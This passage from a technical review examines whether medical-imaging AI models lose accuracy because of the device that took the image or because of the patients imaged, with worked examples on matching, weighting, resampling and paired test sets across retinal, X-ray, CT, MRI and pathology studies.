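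| Age-related macular degeneration | 366 | 0.976 | 0.909 |
| Other | 758 | 0.828 | 0.740 |
| Hypertensive retinopathy (damage from high blood pressure) | 283 | 0.864 | 0.690 |
| Haemorrhage not caused by diabetes | 96 | 0.804 | 0.569 |

Detection of diabetic retinopathy held up on the unfamiliar camera, while the AUC fell by 0.174 for hypertensive retinopathy and by 0.235 for haemorrhage. The fall for hypertensive retinopathy is more reliable, because all 20 combinations did worse on the Nikon images, by 0.10 to 0.28. For haemorrhage, the confidence intervals for the two cameras overlap, and the average fall over the 20 combinations is only 0.09. The selected combination had the highest Canon test score of the 20, and with only 96 positive images to divide between training and testing, luck probably inflated that score and made the fall look larger.

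The twelfth task was to grade diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4. Tang scored it with quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the specialist's grades and penalises each error by the square of its size in grades. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At a resolution of 392 pixels, the score of a gradient-boosting classifier (a sequence of small decision trees) fell from 0.692 on the Canon to 0.527 on the Nikon. The score of a support vector machine, which separates the grades with boundaries in the space of features, rose from 0.635 to 0.705. Both classifiers used the same features of the same photographs, and each scored higher on the same camera at the other three resolutions. The size and even the direction of a camera's effect can therefore depend on the model.

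Some scores were higher on the Nikon, which its poorer pictures can't easily explain. With logistic regression at 672 pixels, the AUC for macular oedema rose from 0.927 to 0.990, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. This may be because the oedema was more obvious in the Nikon patients who had it.

The specialist also judged 18.6% of the Nikon images inadequate in at least one respect, compared with 8.8% of the Canon images. Nearly all of this difference comes from framing, as 15.8% of Nikon images and 4.8% of Canon images didn't show enough of the retina around the optic nerve and macula. Focus was slightly better on the Nikon. Framing depends partly on how the photographer lines up the camera and how still the patient sits, so the staff of one clinic could have caused much of the difference.

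Whether to correct for image quality depends on what caused the differences in quality. If the Nikon makes framing harder, bad framing is part of the camera's effect, and dropping the badly framed images would hide that part. If one clinic's staff were less careful, the problem would remain after the clinic bought a Canon. If the patients had trouble keeping still, the bad framing is a population difference. Tang says the data are not sufficient to fully separate the effects of camera and image quality.

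The clinics raise a similar problem. If each clinic owned only one kind of camera, a comparison of cameras would also be a comparison of clinics. The public files don't show whether they did. *A Brazilian Multilabel Ophthalmological Dataset (BRSET)* (Nakayama, Goncalves and colleagues, 2026) lists the columns in the current release, which include the camera and the patient's age, sex and other illnesses, but not the clinic. The team also removed the examination dates to protect privacy. Tang found a refurbished Nikon listed at about 35,000 reais and a Canon at about 95,000, so poorer clinics might buy the Nikon, and their patients might arrive with more advanced disease.

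Training a second model on Nikon images would help show how much of each fall came from a harder test set, as the model trained at the NIH did for the Mount Sinai X-ray model. In *Deep Learning for Multi-Label Disease Classification of Retinal Images*, Gould, Yang and Clifton (2024) had already divided BRSET by camera, trained one network on each camera's images and tested it on the other's.

### Four cameras and no patient data

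Companies often report results separately for each camera to show that their software works on all of them. In *Comparative Analysis of AI and Ophthalmologist Grading in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, Aduriz-Lorenzo, Rajagopal and colleagues (2026) tested DRISTi, a screening system made by Artelus, which employs some of the authors. The study has about 190 images per camera. The results below are for more-than-mild retinopathy.

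| Camera | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topcon NWC 400 | 93.2% | 86.2% | 0.89 |
| Canon CR2 | 93.6% | 86.9% | 0.90 |
| Zeiss VISUCAM 500 | 94.1% | 98.7% | 0.94 |
| CrystalVue NFC 600/700 | 100% | 100% | 0.99 |

Aduriz-Lorenzo and colleagues call this performance consistent across cameras, though the AUCs differ by as much as 0.10. The study cannot show what caused these differences, because the images came from several hospitals and community screening programmes and the anonymised dataset had no demographic or clinical data.

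The false alarms suggest one way in which differences between patients could have affected the results. The system wrongly flagged 41 images, 23 of which the ophthalmologist had graded as mild retinopathy. It flagged roughly one in eight of the study's mild cases, compared with one in 24 of the images without retinopathy. A camera used on more people with mild disease would therefore have a lower specificity even if its pictures were just as good. The team also excluded blurred, dark and incomplete images. Producing such images is one of the main ways a poor camera lowers accuracy, so the results apply only to pictures that came out well.

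### Matching and weighting

If the patients imaged on each device differ in ways the hospital has recorded, an analyst can adjust for the difference. *Matching* selects patients from each device so that the two groups have the same mix of ages, diseases or other recorded characteristics. *Weighting* keeps all the patients but counts some more than others to make the two mixes the same.

Suppose a network uses two cameras, A and B, and the following figures are a model's sensitivity.

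| | Sensitivity, young | Sensitivity, old | Share who are young | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 80% | 0.920 |
| Camera B | 0.95 | 0.76 | 30% | 0.817 |

The crude gap is 10.3 percentage points, although the cameras perform equally well in the young and differ by only 4 points in the old. Most of the gap arises because B's patients are older. To remove that part, the analyst calculates the sensitivity each camera would have with the same reference mix of patients:

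Adjusted sensitivity of camera d = Σ S(d, x) · P(x), summed over all types of patient x.

S(d, x) is the sensitivity of camera d among patients of type x, and P(x) is the share of that type in the reference mix. With camera A's age mix as the reference, camera B's adjusted sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.76 × 0.2 = 0.912. Camera A's sensitivity stays at 0.920, so the gap shrinks to 0.8 percentage points.

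Weighting gives the same answer one patient at a time. Each patient on camera B receives the weight

w(x) = P(x ∣ A) / P(x ∣ B),

the share of that type among A's patients divided by its share among B's. A young patient on B counts as 0.8 / 0.3 = 2.67 people, and an old one as 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29. The adjusted sensitivity is the total weight of the patients the model diagnosed correctly, divided by the total weight of all the patients.

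With many characteristics, some types contain only one or two people. Analysts then usually fit a model to predict the *propensity score* e(x), the probability that a patient with characteristics x went to camera A. They weight each patient on B by e(x) / (1 − e(x)), which is proportional to the ratio above, and a constant factor doesn't change the result.

Matching and weighting both reduce precision. Suppose camera B has 1,000 patients with the disease, 300 young and 700 old. Matching to camera A's age mix keeps all 300 young patients but only 75 of the old ones. Weighting keeps everyone, but the result is about as precise as one from 457 equally weighted patients, because the 300 young patients receive most of the weight.

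The gap also depends on the reference age mix. With B's age mix applied to both cameras, A's sensitivity becomes 0.845 and the gap is 2.8 points instead of 0.8. Both figures are correct, because camera and age interact: the camera matters only for older patients, so its average effect is larger in an older population. A clinic that wants to estimate camera B's effect on sensitivity in its own patients should use its own age mix.

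Matching and weighting both require the patient groups scanned on each device to overlap. In the training data for *CNN-Based Device-Agnostic Feature Extraction From ONH OCT Scans*, everyone scanned on one company's device was of African ancestry and everyone scanned on the other two companies' devices was European, so neither method can compare the first company's device with the others.

### Differences that nobody recorded

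Adjustment makes the groups alike only in the characteristics the analyst includes. Suppose that cataracts lower the model's sensitivity by 20 percentage points on either camera and are 20 percentage points more common among B's older patients than among A's. Cataracts alone would then make sensitivity in older patients 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 lower on B than on A. This is the entire difference between 0.80 and 0.76, so the cameras would be equally good. If cataracts were instead 20 percentage points *less* common among B's older patients, the true difference between the cameras would be 0.08, twice the observed difference.

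If an unrecorded characteristic has the same effect on both devices, the false gap within each group equals that effect multiplied by the difference in how common the characteristic is between the two devices' patients. A larger test set doesn't reduce this error. But an analyst can calculate how large an unrecorded difference would have to be to explain the result, then ask doctors whether a difference of that size is plausible. Imaging the same patients on both devices avoids the problem. Mukherjee, De Silva and colleagues (2024) did this with two retinal scanners in *Validation of Deep Learning–Based Automatic Retinal Layer Segmentation Algorithms*.

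BRSET's records limit how closely an analyst can match patients across cameras. Age is missing for a third of the entries, so matching on age would mean dropping those entries or guessing the ages. The severity of retinopathy is recorded, but the specialist graded it from the photograph. If one camera fails to show small lesions, some of its moderate cases will be graded "mild", and matching on the grade will pair them with patients who are less ill.

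### X-ray and mammography machines within one collection

In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) matched images from different machines as a reference for testing a simulation method. They compared chest X-rays from machines made by Philips and IDC, using PadChest, a collection from one Spanish hospital. Pneumonia was present in 6.1% of the Philips test images and 2.0% of the IDC ones, which would have distorted the result because their measure, average precision, tends to rise when a disease is more common.

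They divided the images into eight groups by pneumonia status and four age bands. From the second manufacturer's images, they drew the largest random sample with the same group proportions as the first manufacturer's test set. The scarcest group limits the sample's size. Matching the IDC images to the Philips mix kept 2,542 of 10,837 images, and matching the Philips images to the IDC mix kept 6,179 of 7,156.

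Models trained on IDC images did worse on the matched Philips images than on IDC images, but models trained on Philips images did better on the matched IDC images than on Philips ones. If unfamiliarity with the machine were the only problem, performance should have fallen in both directions. The Philips images seem to have been harder regardless of which machine's images the models were trained on. Either the Philips machine shows pneumonia less clearly, or its patients were harder to diagnose in ways that age and pneumonia status do not capture. The second explanation is plausible because the threefold difference in pneumonia rates suggests that the hospital used the two makes for different kinds of patient.

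Stammel and colleagues also compared mammography machines within EMBED, a collection from Emory University. They trained models to sort breasts into four categories by density, the proportion of dense tissue. The training images came from one machine, the Selenia Dimensions, and the test images came from three others, with each test set matched to the original mix of densities. The AUC fell by amounts that varied between machines. Because of the matching, different proportions of dense breasts can't explain the drop, but the women could still have differed in age or breast size.

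The largest recent test of mammography models, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), includes no performance comparison that holds the patient population fixed. It tested 15 foundation models on 15 datasets from 12 countries. For breast density, the average AUC was 0.092 lower on external datasets than on the training source, but each external dataset has different patients as well as different machines. The machines' manufacturer appears only in a plot of the models' features.

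This limits what the benchmark can show about equipment. The model Mammo-FM predicted radiologists' suspicion ratings much better than its closest rival did, but only on two of the five external datasets. One consists of contrast-enhanced mammograms from Egypt and the other of scanned films from the United States. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that Mammo-FM handles differences in image acquisition better. But radiologists had rated 54% of the Egyptian exams and 80% of the American ones as suspicious or worse, against 10% of the Vietnamese exams used for training. Mammo-FM may instead be better at grading suspicious findings. EMBED is among the benchmark's 15 datasets, so a future version could compare the models on each machine within EMBED.

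### Scanner makes in seven datasets

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) made the broadest attempt to measure scanner effects in this way in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, using networks that are now old. They divided seven public datasets by scanner manufacturer. In most cases they trained one network on each manufacturer's images and tested each network on both sets. They repeated every run ten times with different random splits. Average AUC fell by 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT when the test images came from a different manufacturer than the training images.

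Guo and colleagues attribute this order to physics and standardisation. MRI has many settings that alter the contrast between tissues, whereas CT settings are much more uniform. The explanation is reasonable, but the averages give it little support. The X-ray figure comes from one Brazilian hospital, where one network lost 0.018 and the other 0.116. The MRI figure depends heavily on one prostate result, and without it the average loss is 0.034, close to the loss for CT.

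| Prostate MRI | Tested on Siemens | Tested on other makes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Siemens | 0.791 | 0.505 |
| Trained on other makes | 0.657 | 0.692 |

The network trained on Siemens scans had an AUC 0.286 lower on scans from other makes than on Siemens scans. The network trained on those other makes had an AUC of only 0.692 on them, 0.099 below the Siemens network's AUC on Siemens scans. About a third of the drop may therefore come from a harder test set or less useful training data, and the remaining 0.187 from the Siemens network not having been trained on the other makes. These shares are approximate because the two networks had different amounts of training data.

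This calculation also doesn't show that the scanners were responsible. The prostate scans came from three Dutch hospitals, and if the hospitals owned different makes of scanner, the two groups differed in their patients as well. The average loss was 0.03 for the five datasets that each came from a single institution, and 0.10 for the two, including the prostate scans, that came from several. One extreme result dominates the second average, but we would expect this pattern if some of the apparent scanner effect came from differences between hospitals. Guo and colleagues mention bias from patient populations as a possible confounder but leave it out of their explanation.

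### Retraining only the stage that depends on the device

A model's design can help locate the cause of a failure. In *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) built a system to analyse optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are three-dimensional images of the retina made with near-infrared light. The data came from Moorfields Eye Hospital, whose 32 sites in and around London used two main types of OCT scanner.

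The system has two stages. A segmentation network turns the scan into a map that assigns each point to one of 15 classes, such as a retinal layer, fluid or an image artefact. A classification network reads only this map and recommends how urgently the patient should see a specialist. In the causal diagram, the first stage corresponds to estimating the anatomy Z from the image X, and the second works from Z alone. A new scanner should therefore disrupt the first stage but not the second.

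De Fauw and colleagues trained the first stage of their system, a segmentation network, on 877 Topcon scans with hand-drawn outlines, and the second stage on segmentation maps from 14,884 scans with known outcomes. On 997 new patients scanned with the original type of device, the system made the wrong referral decision in 5.5% of cases. On 116 patients scanned with a Heidelberg Spectralis, the error rate was 46.6%. The segmentation network had wrongly labeled tissue as extra retinal layers because it looked different in the Spectralis scans.

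Next they added 152 Spectralis scans with hand-drawn outlines to the training data and retrained the segmentation network, leaving the classification network unchanged. The system's errors in the same 116 patients fell from 54 to 4, an error rate of 3.4%.

The retraining result is better evidence than an ordinary comparison of devices, because the test patients were the same before and after. Correct tissue maps removed nearly all the errors, which would not have happened if the Spectralis patients had had forms of disease that the classification network could not recognize. The scans added for retraining came from new patients as well as a new scanner, so differences in anatomy may have contributed a little. Retraining the segmentation network with 152 extra Topcon scans would have tested this.

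The team also tested the system on 61 scans from a third type of scanner, the Zeiss Cirrus. The original system had an error rate of 16.4%, and retraining the segmentation network with six outlined Cirrus scans reduced it to 9.8%.

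## Comparing patient groups imaged on the same equipment

Researchers can also keep the device fixed and vary the patients. They train a model at one hospital, then compare its accuracy in two groups that the hospital imaged on the same machines with the same settings. If one group resembles the training population and the other resembles a new population, the second group gives the model's accuracy for the old device and the new population, and the difference in accuracy between the groups is the population effect.

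As with the Mount Sinai X-ray model, training a second model on the new group helps show whether those patients are harder for any model to diagnose or just differ from the patients in the first model's training data.

### Drawing a balanced test set

Two groups of patients at one hospital usually differ in more than the characteristic under study. *Test-set resampling* evens out the other differences by drawing a new sample from an existing test set, as Stammel and colleagues did to compare X-ray machines. To compare men with women, for example, a researcher would take these steps:

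1. Sort each sex's images into cells by age, disease and device. Two age bands, two disease states and two machines make eight cells.
2. Choose the share of the sample that each cell should supply, using the same shares for both sexes.
3. Draw images at random from each cell until both samples have those shares.
4. Run the model on both samples with its usual threshold and compare the results.
5. Repeat the draw many times to see how much the results vary by chance.

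Resampling serves the same purpose as weighting and also requires overlap. Drawing with replacement repeats some images, so a scarce cell doesn't limit the sample size, but the copies add no information.

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, 2021) raised the concern that models may be racially biased in underdiagnosis (calling an ill patient healthy). *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) used resampling to examine this suspected bias.

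Glocker and colleagues trained networks on two American collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. One label was "no finding", and a false positive for it is an underdiagnosis. They set a single threshold for all patients, at which the underdiagnosis rate was 20%. They then resampled the test sets with replacement so that the racial groups had equal sizes, similar ages and equal rates of disease.

| Underdiagnosis rate | White | Asian | Black |
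|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, original test set | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| CheXpert, resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| MIMIC-CXR, original test set | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| MIMIC-CXR, resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |

Most of the gap disappeared. Black patients in the original test sets were five to seven years younger on average than White patients, and this label depends heavily on age. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a different model's underdiagnosis rates in MIMIC-CXR differ by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

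Glocker and colleagues also tested each network on the collection it had not been trained on. The underdiagnosis rates for Black patients were again 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR. This suggests that the gaps came from the mix of patients in each test set rather than from a bias each network had learned from its training data.

For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), by contrast, the gap in the CheXpert data was almost the same after resampling, with a sensitivity of 78% for White patients and 72% for Black patients. In MIMIC-CXR, sensitivity was 85% and 80%. However, the AUC in MIMIC-CXR was slightly higher for Black patients (0.90 against 0.89), so the network ranked them at least as well but gave them lower scores. A different threshold could close the sensitivity gap there.

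The confidence intervals after resampling look too narrow. For "no finding" in Black CheXpert patients, the interval for the true positive rate shrank from 0.80–0.88 to 0.80–0.82, although no patients had been added. The calculation probably treated copies of the same image as separate images.

Resampling also cannot correct wrong labels, as Glocker and colleagues point out. If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, the reference diagnoses contain the same error. The samples were not balanced by device or view either. Older patients may be more likely to have portable X-rays, so equalising age may also have changed the mix of machines. The original gap may therefore have come partly from equipment.

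### Age and sex in abdominal CT

In *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024) kept the test patients the same and changed the training patients. They used CT scans of 1,582 people from two public collections, TotalSegmentator and AMOS, and trained networks to outline the kidneys, liver and pancreas. Within each collection, they trained one network on men and another on women, then tested both on each sex. They did the same with people under 50 and people over 70.

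Their *performance gap* is the change in score when the training patients come from the other group, divided by the average of the two scores:

ΔP = [P(other) − P(own)] / {½ · [P(other) + P(own)]} × 100%

P(own) is the score on a test group after training on the same group, and P(other) is the score on that test group after training on the other group. For men's right kidneys in TotalSegmentator, the Dice score was 0.95 after training on men and 0.89 after training on women, a gap of −5.9% using the unrounded scores.

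For comparison, they trained on one collection and tested on the other, using samples with similar ages and sexes. The table shows the Dice score gaps for sex in TotalSegmentator and for the change of collection.

| Organ | Women, after training on men | Men, after training on women | AMOS, after training on TotalSegmentator | TotalSegmentator, after training on AMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right kidney | +3.6% | −5.9% | +0.5% | −1.1% |
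| Left kidney | +2.5% | −6.2% | −3.6% | −3.9% |
| Liver | +1.6% | −0.7% | +0.4% | −4.7% |
| Pancreas | +4.2% | −2.8% | +0.2% | −10.7% |

In Čevora and colleagues' full results, the change of collection seems to matter more than age and sex, although they conclude that the two matter about equally. They put the statistically significant gaps in Dice score at 1–6% for age and sex and 5–11% for the change of collection. Averaged over all 32 combinations of collection, organ and test group, training on the other age or sex group lowered the Dice score by only 0.1%, because gains and losses cancelled out. Changing the collection lowered it by 2.9% on average.

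The first two columns of results also show that training on men gave better outlines for both sexes. If unfamiliar anatomy were the main problem, training on men should have lowered women's scores. Čevora and colleagues suggest that men's scans were better training data because men's organs varied more in size. For example, the standard deviation of left kidney volume in TotalSegmentator was 80 millilitres in men and 69 in women. A model can therefore do worse on a group because the model's training data lacked variety, even if the group's age or sex has little direct effect.

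The comparison only partly controlled for equipment. TotalSegmentator's scans came from 16 scanners at nine sites, and its records give each patient's institution but not the scanner model. AMOS used five scanners at two sites and recorded the model. The researchers matched the groups on scanner, site and type of study as closely as the records allowed, but they call isolating a single variable "a near-impossible task". The effect of changing collections also can't be attributed to equipment alone, because the collections differ in their patients' diseases.

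### From adults to children

Children differ from adults in anatomy, in the diseases they get and in how those diseases look on an X-ray. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) measured how the shift from adults to children affected the performance of six foundation models and two ordinary networks. They trained each model to recognise five labels on adult X-rays from VinDr-CXR, then tested it on other adults from VinDr-CXR and on children from PediCXR. In one version of the experiment, they trained only a simple classifier on each model's existing features, and in another they retrained the whole network. The table gives average AUCs for five of the eight models.

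| Model | Adults, classifier only | Children, classifier only | Adults, whole network | Children, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.923 | 0.792 | 0.932 | 0.788 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.854 | 0.750 | 0.860 | 0.718 |
| DINOv2 | 0.834 | 0.572 | 0.847 | 0.711 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.776 | 0.561 | 0.884 | 0.664 |
| BioViL-T | 0.807 | 0.392 | 0.879 | 0.682 |

Every model did worse on children, but by widely varying amounts. RAD-DINO and DINOv2 have the same architecture and size, but RAD-DINO was pretrained on chest X-rays and DINOv2 on ordinary pictures. With only a classifier added, DINOv2 lost twice as much AUC as RAD-DINO. Harder cases alone can't easily explain this difference, because both models were tested on the same children.

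The adults and children in the benchmark come from different collections, and Inácio and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of age from other differences between the collections, such as image acquisition. To reconcile the two sets of labels, they merged three kinds of pneumonia in PediCXR into one label and left out diagnoses that appeared in only one collection. The label "Other diseases" appears in both collections but may cover different illnesses in children and adults.

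The labelling procedure also differed. Three radiologists read each adult training image, and a disease counted as present if any of them reported it. One radiologist read each child's image. If each reader wrongly reported a disease in 5% of healthy people, and their mistakes were independent, the rule for adults would mislabel 14% of healthy people and the rule for children 5%. Some findings were also rare in the children, which makes the average AUC less reliable.

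PediCXR also includes 7,728 training images, which researchers could use to train a second model for comparison.

The threshold may be part of the problem in practice. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* evaluated a commercial tool for adults on children and found that new thresholds improved its performance, especially in younger children. But new thresholds can't undo the losses in the table, because those are losses of AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

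### Different images from the same hospital

One hospital may image its patients in different ways, as Mount Sinai did in its wards and emergency department. For a standard chest X-ray, called the posteroanterior (PA) view, the patient stands with their chest against the detector, and the X-rays enter through the back. A patient too ill to stand usually has a portable X-ray in bed, called the anteroposterior (AP) view, with the detector behind the back and the X-rays entering through the front. The heart looks larger in this view because it is farther from the detector, and a patient lying down often can't breathe in as deeply.

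Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, points out that the view therefore carries information about both technique and illness. Portable images make up 60.5% of the frontal X-rays from the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC-CXR, according to Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*.

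Even on the same machine, exposure and processing can also depend on the patient. A larger body absorbs and scatters more radiation, so the machine or its operator increases the exposure. Software then adjusts the brightness and contrast based on the image's contents.

### Race and acquisition in chest X-rays

Research on whether models can recognise a patient's race shows how hard it is to separate these influences. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social rather than biological category. The networks identified Black patients with an AUC of at least 0.98 on the collection used for training and at least 0.95 on two other American collections. Radiologists are not known to be able to identify race from medical images.

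The researchers then looked for an explanation. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together predicted it with an AUC of 0.65. The networks still predicted race well when the researchers removed the brightest parts of the image, which include bone, or used only a ninth of the image. Networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital site could also predict race.

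The last result shows that differences between machines cannot be the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out differences in view, exposure or processing on the same machine. Success at other hospitals makes local habits an unlikely explanation, though race and imaging practice could still be linked at all three hospitals. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert patients were imaged by the same processes, "presumably independently of race".

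Lotter (2024) challenged that presumption in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites this study as evidence that technical factors such as the x-ray view contribute heavily to AI's ability to detect race. Lotter also found that reducing the influence of the acquisition factors reduced underdiagnosis bias.

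An example shows how the view could cause such a bias. Suppose a model underdiagnoses 14% of ill patients on portable images and 24% on standard ones, whatever their race. If 60% of one group's images are portable, that group's underdiagnosis rate is 18%. If 30% of another group's images are portable, that group's rate is 21%. Setting a separate threshold for each view, so that the rate is 18% on both views, would remove the gap without using patients' race.

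But a difference of this size in the use of portable machines could explain only a small part of the networks' ability to recognise race. Guessing a patient's group from the view alone would give an AUC of 0.65 in this example, well below 0.95. A single yes-or-no clue like the view would reach 0.95 only if it differed almost completely between the groups. Acquisition can contribute to the signal while other information in the image provides the rest, so Lotter's result is compatible with that of Gichoya and colleagues.

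Sutariya and Petersen excluded side views, following Lotter, and still found some racial information in the features of a diagnostic model. The AUC for race was 0.639 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.623 on CheXpert. These scores are much lower than those of Gichoya and colleagues, partly because the model had been trained to recognise disease rather than race. Cropping the images around the lungs lowered the CheXpert AUC to 0.593 and barely changed diagnostic accuracy. Some of the racial information in CheXpert may therefore have come from outside the lungs, where body shape and image framing can differ. The remaining images included both AP and PA views, so the study did not remove the difference between portable and standard X-rays.

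Brightness is just as ambiguous. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the signal for race lies in the grey levels rather than the anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen report that the number of pixels of each shade is enough to predict race. This count discards the shape of the body but still depends on its tissues, as well as on exposure and processing.

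A model that can recognise race doesn't necessarily use it for diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues could predict race about as well from the features of a network trained only on ordinary photographs as from those of their X-ray networks. Kim and colleagues tested this more directly on MIMIC-CXR, where simple classifiers could tell Black from White patients using foundation models' features, with an average AUC of 0.83. Removing the part of the features that linearly predicted race lowered the AUC for diagnosis by only 0.0015 on average, and the gap between racial groups hardly changed, from 0.071 to 0.070. A more complex classifier could still recover race, so this doesn't show that a more complex diagnostic model would ignore it. It does suggest that removing racial information from a model's features is a poor way to correct unequal performance.

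### When the patient determines the equipment

If frail patients get portable X-rays because they can't stand, their condition determines the choice of machine, and the machine then affects the image and lowers accuracy. Whether to count that drop as a population effect or an equipment effect depends on the decision the result will inform.

Suppose a hospital measures a model's sensitivity in younger and older patients:

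| | Standard X-ray | Portable X-ray | Share portable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 90% | 80% | 20% | 88% |
| Older patients | 87% | 77% | 70% | 80% |

The overall gap in sensitivity is 8 percentage points, but it is 3 points among patients who had the same type of X-ray. The other 5 points arise because older patients have portable X-rays more often, by 50 percentage points, and a portable X-ray lowers sensitivity by 10 points.

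A clinic that expects more older patients and will image them in the usual way should use the 8-point gap, because balancing the test set by machine would hide most of the performance loss the clinic can expect. A developer who wants to know whether disease is harder to recognise in older bodies should use the 3-point gap. A hospital deciding whether to buy better portable machines needs the 10-point difference between the types of X-ray, if it reflects the machines rather than the patients sent to them. In an audit of unequal care, the full 8-point gap matters to patients, and knowing how much of it is linked to equipment helps the hospital choose a remedy.

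Causal researchers call the 8-point gap a *total effect* and the 3-point gap a *direct effect*. Balancing the test set by machine isn't enough to estimate the direct effect. A hospital might use portable X-rays for anyone who is either frail or seriously ill. A 30-year-old would then usually need to be seriously ill to get one, while a 90-year-old might get one only because standing is difficult. Among patients with portable X-rays, the younger ones would be sicker than the older ones, so comparing age groups within this group would introduce a difference in severity. The analyst would also have to match patients on how ill they were and on why staff chose the portable machine, which an image file doesn't usually record.

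## Imaging the same eye or tissue sample on several devices

A *paired test set* contains images of the same patients or specimens from two or more devices. Each subject is its own control because age, ancestry, severity, unrecorded illnesses and anatomy are the same in each image. The comparison therefore needs no matching or weighting, and a difference between a subject's images reflects acquisition shift. For every subject, the test shows both C(A) and C(B), the model's success or failure on devices A and B.

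Both images need the same reference diagnosis. If a specialist grades each photograph separately, a lesion that one camera fails to show will also be missing from the reference grade for that camera's photograph, and the model's failure to detect it will be scored as correct. A biopsy or a grade from a third, better device avoids this problem.

Paired test sets are easiest to build in pathology because rescanning a glass slide harms no one, whereas a second X-ray or CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation.

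### Measures for paired images

Suppose a clinic photographs 200 eyes with diabetic retinopathy, one per patient, with both camera A and camera B. It then runs the same model with the same threshold on all 400 photographs.

| | Detected on B | Missed on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected on A | 176 | 14 | 190 |
| Missed on A | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Sensitivity is 95% on A and 90% on B. The 182 eyes with the same result on both cameras don't help to decide which camera is better. *McNemar's test* uses only the other 18. If the cameras were equally good, each of those eyes would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 is

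p = 2 × [C(18,0) + C(18,1) + C(18,2) + C(18,3) + C(18,4)] / 2¹⁸ = 2 × 4,048 / 262,144 ≈ 0.03,

where C(18,k) is the number of ways to choose k eyes out of 18.

If the clinic had instead photographed 200 patients on A and a different 200 on B, and found the same two sensitivities, a standard test of two proportions would give a p-value of about 0.06. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −0.1 to 10.1 percentage points, compared with 0.9 to 9.1 for the paired design. Pairing is more precise because an eye that is easy to diagnose on one camera is usually easy on the other, and this shared variation cancels out. Pairing also removes any bias from differences between the two groups of patients, which a p-value does not account for.

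McNemar's test treats the pairs as independent. Many studies photograph both eyes of each patient, and the two eyes tend to have similar disease. An analyst can allow for this by resampling whole patients instead of single eyes.

A model can have equal sensitivity on images from two cameras and still give different results for individual patients. Suppose it had detected disease in nine eyes only on the first camera's images and in nine others only on the second's. Both sensitivities would be 92.5% and McNemar's test would show no difference, yet 18 of the 200 patients would get a result that depends on the camera. Measures of agreement capture these differences. In the original example, the model's decisions agree for 91% of eyes, but because it detects disease in nearly every eye on both cameras, they would agree for 86% by chance alone. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance: (0.91 − 0.86)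 / (1 − 0.86) = 0.36. *Fleiss' kappa* does the same for more than two devices.

A third measure uses the model's score before any threshold is applied. For each subject, the analyst subtracts the score on device A from the score on device B. The average of these differences shows whether one device systematically raises or lowers scores, and their spread shows how much the effect varies between subjects. This measure can reveal a shift too small to change many decisions.

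### Scanner differences that unpaired data hide

In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned each of 48 glass slides on five scanners. They used software to align the scans, then cut out the same ten regions from all five scans of each slide. The resulting dataset, also called SCORPION, has 480 tissue samples and 2,400 images.

The researchers first compared the scanners without matching scans of the same tissue. They plotted the brightness and contrast of each colour, along with features from a network trained on ordinary photographs. The scanners overlapped so much that they could have seemed to have no major differences. The researchers then chose one scanner as a reference and subtracted its values from those of the other four scans of the same tissue. This removed differences between tissue samples that had hidden the differences between scanners, and the scanners now separated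 clearly in the network's features.

Ryu and colleagues also trained a network to mark cancer, the supporting tissue around it and background, using images from only two of the five scanners. They ran it on every SCORPION image and calculated the Dice score between its outlines of the same tissue for each of the ten pairs of scanners. The average score was 0.849, and the score for the worst pair was 0.756.

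The paper's training method, SimCons, makes a recoloured copy of each training image and penalises the network when its outlines for the two versions differ. With the best recolouring technique, the average rose to 0.903 and the worst pair to 0.854. Accuracy on a separate set of labelled images also rose, from 0.800 to 0.821.

The separate accuracy test matters because the SCORPION scores compare the network's outlines with each other, not with a reference outline. A network that labelled everything as background would be perfectly consistent. Ryu and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they made the penalty too strong, as the network moved towards trivial predictions and its accuracy fell.

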